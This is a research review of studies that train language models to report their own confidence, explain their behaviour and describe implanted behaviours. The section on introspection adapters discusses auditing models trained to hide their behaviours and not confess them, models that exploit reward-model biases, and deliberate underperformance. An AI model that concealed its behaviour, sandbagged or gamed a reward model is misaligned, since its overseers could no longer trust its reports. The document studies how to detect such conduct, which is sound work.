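### Rewarding agreement directly

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) used agreement among a model's attempts as a target for reinforcement learning. The model states a confidence for each sentence it writes, and the researchers estimate its internal confidence from how consistently its other responses agree with that sentence. They measure faithfulness as the share of sentences for which the two numbers are close. The reward combines faithfulness with correctness, calibration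 against outcomes and use of the required format.

Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict *F* for its own response. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the faithfulness part of its advantage is multiplied by

$$1 + Z, \qquad Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F)^2$$

so a response gets more reinforcement if the model judged it accurately. The table shows a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, averaged over ten question sets.

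| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.83 |

All the reinforcement learning used a single question set, PopQA. For Qwen, the multiplier mattered mainly on the other nine sets, where it raised the average score from 0.48 to 0.83. It raised the PopQA score from 0.75 to 0.85.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to better self-assessment, but the multiplier also almost doubles the weight on above-average faithfulness, even when the self-assessment is poor. For example, if the model predicts 0.7 and the true figure is 0.4, the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. A comparison with a constant multiplier of about 1.9 would show how much of the gain depends on the self-assessment.

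A policy can also become more faithful by changing its answers instead of its reports. If it answers York every time and reports 100%, its faithfulness is perfect. The rewards for correctness and calibration discourage this, but they don't guarantee good answers. When the researchers chose Qwen's training examples at random instead of by the model's own assessments, faithfulness was 0.76, but accuracy fell from 55% before training to 23%.

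*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* measures internal uncertainty from the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B assigns to the answer options when it answers directly. The model's stated confidence tracked this measure better than chance before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved the match. Fine-tuning the model only to choose between answering and delegating also improved its confidence reports. This is direct evidence that training a model's actions can improve its reports, although the training used labelled choices instead of outcome rewards.

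### Explaining behaviour that keeps changing

Any measurement of a model can go out of date as the model trains. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, lists this as an open problem for self-explanation because learning to explain its behaviour may change how the model behaves, which would make the original explanations wrong. Regenerating them throughout training would take a lot of compute.

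The problem was milder than this suggests in experiments by Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026). They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to state whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. Its answers still drifted during this training, although a KL penalty kept them close to the original ones.

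Some of the original explanations no longer described the trained model. In these cases, when the trained model's explanation matched either its old or its new behaviour, it matched the new behaviour 79% of the time (82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for decisions to refuse a request). Without the penalty, the model drifted further and explained its old behaviour better than its current behaviour.

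The training explanations could even come from another model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, while keeping Qwen's answers close to its original ones. Qwen then explained its own behaviour correctly 69% of the time, compared with 88% when the explanations came from Qwen. It still described its own behaviour better than Llama's.

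A plausible reason is that the model has to work out what it would answer without the hint, and the easiest way to do that is to use the computation that produces its answers. That computation gives its current answer, regardless of the explanations it was trained on. Binder and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for self-prediction.

It is less clear how similar the explanations and the behaviour have to be. In one experiment, the researchers regenerated the explanations at every step and made a fixed share of them wrong at random. The effect appeared when at least 70% were right, but not at 60%. This seems to conflict with the success of Llama's explanations, but the experiment with random errors used a learning rate five times higher than usual. At the usual rate, wrong explanations did little harm, so 70% isn't a general threshold. Other results don't fit a simple rule about similarity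 either. Higher learning rates made behaviour drift further and strengthened the effect, while small LoRA adapters caused less drift and showed no effect. Each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, so the experiments don't show whether the skill extends to others.

### Reporting implanted behaviours

Researchers can also give a model a known behaviour and train it to report that behaviour. For *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have such behaviours, for example adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and used a round of DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

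They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and that other researchers had trained not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour among ten guesses 59% of the time. The best alternative, which used only the model's text, reached 53%. Another test used a model with 52 behaviours that exploit the biases of a reward model. The model admitted to 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the goal behind them all, which was to score well with the reward model.

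The adapter generalises much better to new behaviours of familiar kinds than to unfamiliar models. In Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on held-out behaviours of the kinds used to build the adapter. On the unfamiliar models in AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. The adapter is also worse at describing behaviours that were already in the model when the adapter was trained. It described two such behaviours correctly 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. This suggests the adapter partly detects what has changed since its training.

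False reports are common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that were deliberately underperforming, and in 15.8% of responses from similar models that were not. If one model in ten deliberately underperformed, a single report of it would be correct about 19% of the time.

### Changing the state and checking the report

These gains in accuracy don't show whether a report depends on the state it describes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four criteria for an introspective report: accuracy, grounding (which this report calls coupling), a causal influence that stays inside the model, and a representation of the state itself.

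Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of grounding in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report quantities that the researchers could set exactly, such as how active one neuron in Llama-3.2-1B had been at a particular token. After ordinary supervised training, the reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one, the reports for neurons in late layers were unrelated to the new value at all but the last tokens. The model had learned to infer from the text how active the neuron would normally be.

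Some reports did follow the change, with a correlation as high as 0.86 for neurons in the second layer at tokens close to the report. A likely reason is that a later token can receive a value only through the layers above the one that computed it, so values from late layers are hard to pass on.

Tang and colleagues then added replaced values to the training and treated the replacement as the right answer. Nothing in the text predicts a random replacement, so the model has to read it from the activations. This fixed most of the failures and also made reports of natural values more accurate, especially on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. The skill carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers outside the training.

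A model that passes this test may still report its natural states through a different mechanism from the one tested. The researchers found that natural and replaced values travelled through overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads. The models also reported on neurons through a small output attached to the last layer rather than in words, although they did use words to report whether certain learned features were active.

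Other studies changed the activations less precisely. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli copied activations between responses at the position where the model is about to state its confidence. The stated confidence changed accordingly, with effects of 91% in one direction and 89% in the other, while copying at a position in the middle of the question did no better than chance. But any number the model writes depends on the activations just before it, so the same result could occur if the model based its confidence on the length of its answer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that interventions on directions related to certainty changed stated confidence while leaving accuracy mostly intact. This comes closer to testing coupling, if the directions come from the model's certainty about its answer and not from its reports.

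Guo and colleagues copied activations between pairs of questions with the same hint, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer and its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 in the original. Training made the answer and the explanation move together more closely. However, some of the correlation would appear even if the model computed them separately, because the copied activations also carry information about the question.

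Researchers could adapt the method of Tang and colleagues to stated confidence. They would shift the model's activations by random amounts along a probe's direction and train the model to report the shifted reading. This would make the report depend causally on that direction, but researchers would still have to check whether the same shifts affect the model's decisions to recheck its work or abstain.

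### Comparing the report with an outside predictor

A second test trains an outside predictor on the same text and targets. Li requires an introspective model to beat this predictor when both have equal resources, and Song and colleagues set a similar requirement.

In the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, simple classifiers had matched the models. In one experiment, models rated how strongly their own knowledge outweighed a false claim in the prompt, on a three-level scale. On one version, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and a linear classifier was right 50% of the time, although the classifier saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". In another experiment, the researchers defined the labels by an arbitrary direction in the activations, so that the labels could no longer be inferred from the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy then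 fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

Guo and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the drifted model's answers and explanations. The copy's explanations matched the drifted model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the drifted model's own explanations. The comparison is demanding because the copy started as the same network and learned from accurate, up-to-date explanations.

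### Training the model further

If a model's reports are based on its current internal state, they should change when that state later changes, without new training on reports. Guo and colleagues tested this with nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained Qwen to give arbitrary answers to some of these questions while training it to explain its behaviour only on ordinary ones. It then correctly explained how hints affected its answers on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on. A model without the nonsense training explained this model's behaviour no better than chance.

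Memorising those answers and repeating them in its explanations can't account for the model's 79.8% accuracy on nonsense questions it had never seen, where it had to state which arbitrary option it would have chosen without the hint. Its explanations also followed changes in behaviour after training on more realistic data, including ordinary chat and unusually warm, empathetic responses.

A similar experiment on stated confidence would first train a model to report a probe's readings, then continue training with outcome rewards alone. Researchers would measure the model's actual success rate from each of the same partly finished solutions before and after the second stage. They would also refit the probe, since its direction may have moved. If the model's stated confidence on these solutions follows the new success rates and probe readings, the model is still reporting its internal estimate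 after that estimate has changed. If the stated confidence stays at the old values, the first stage taught the model to associate certain text with certain numbers.
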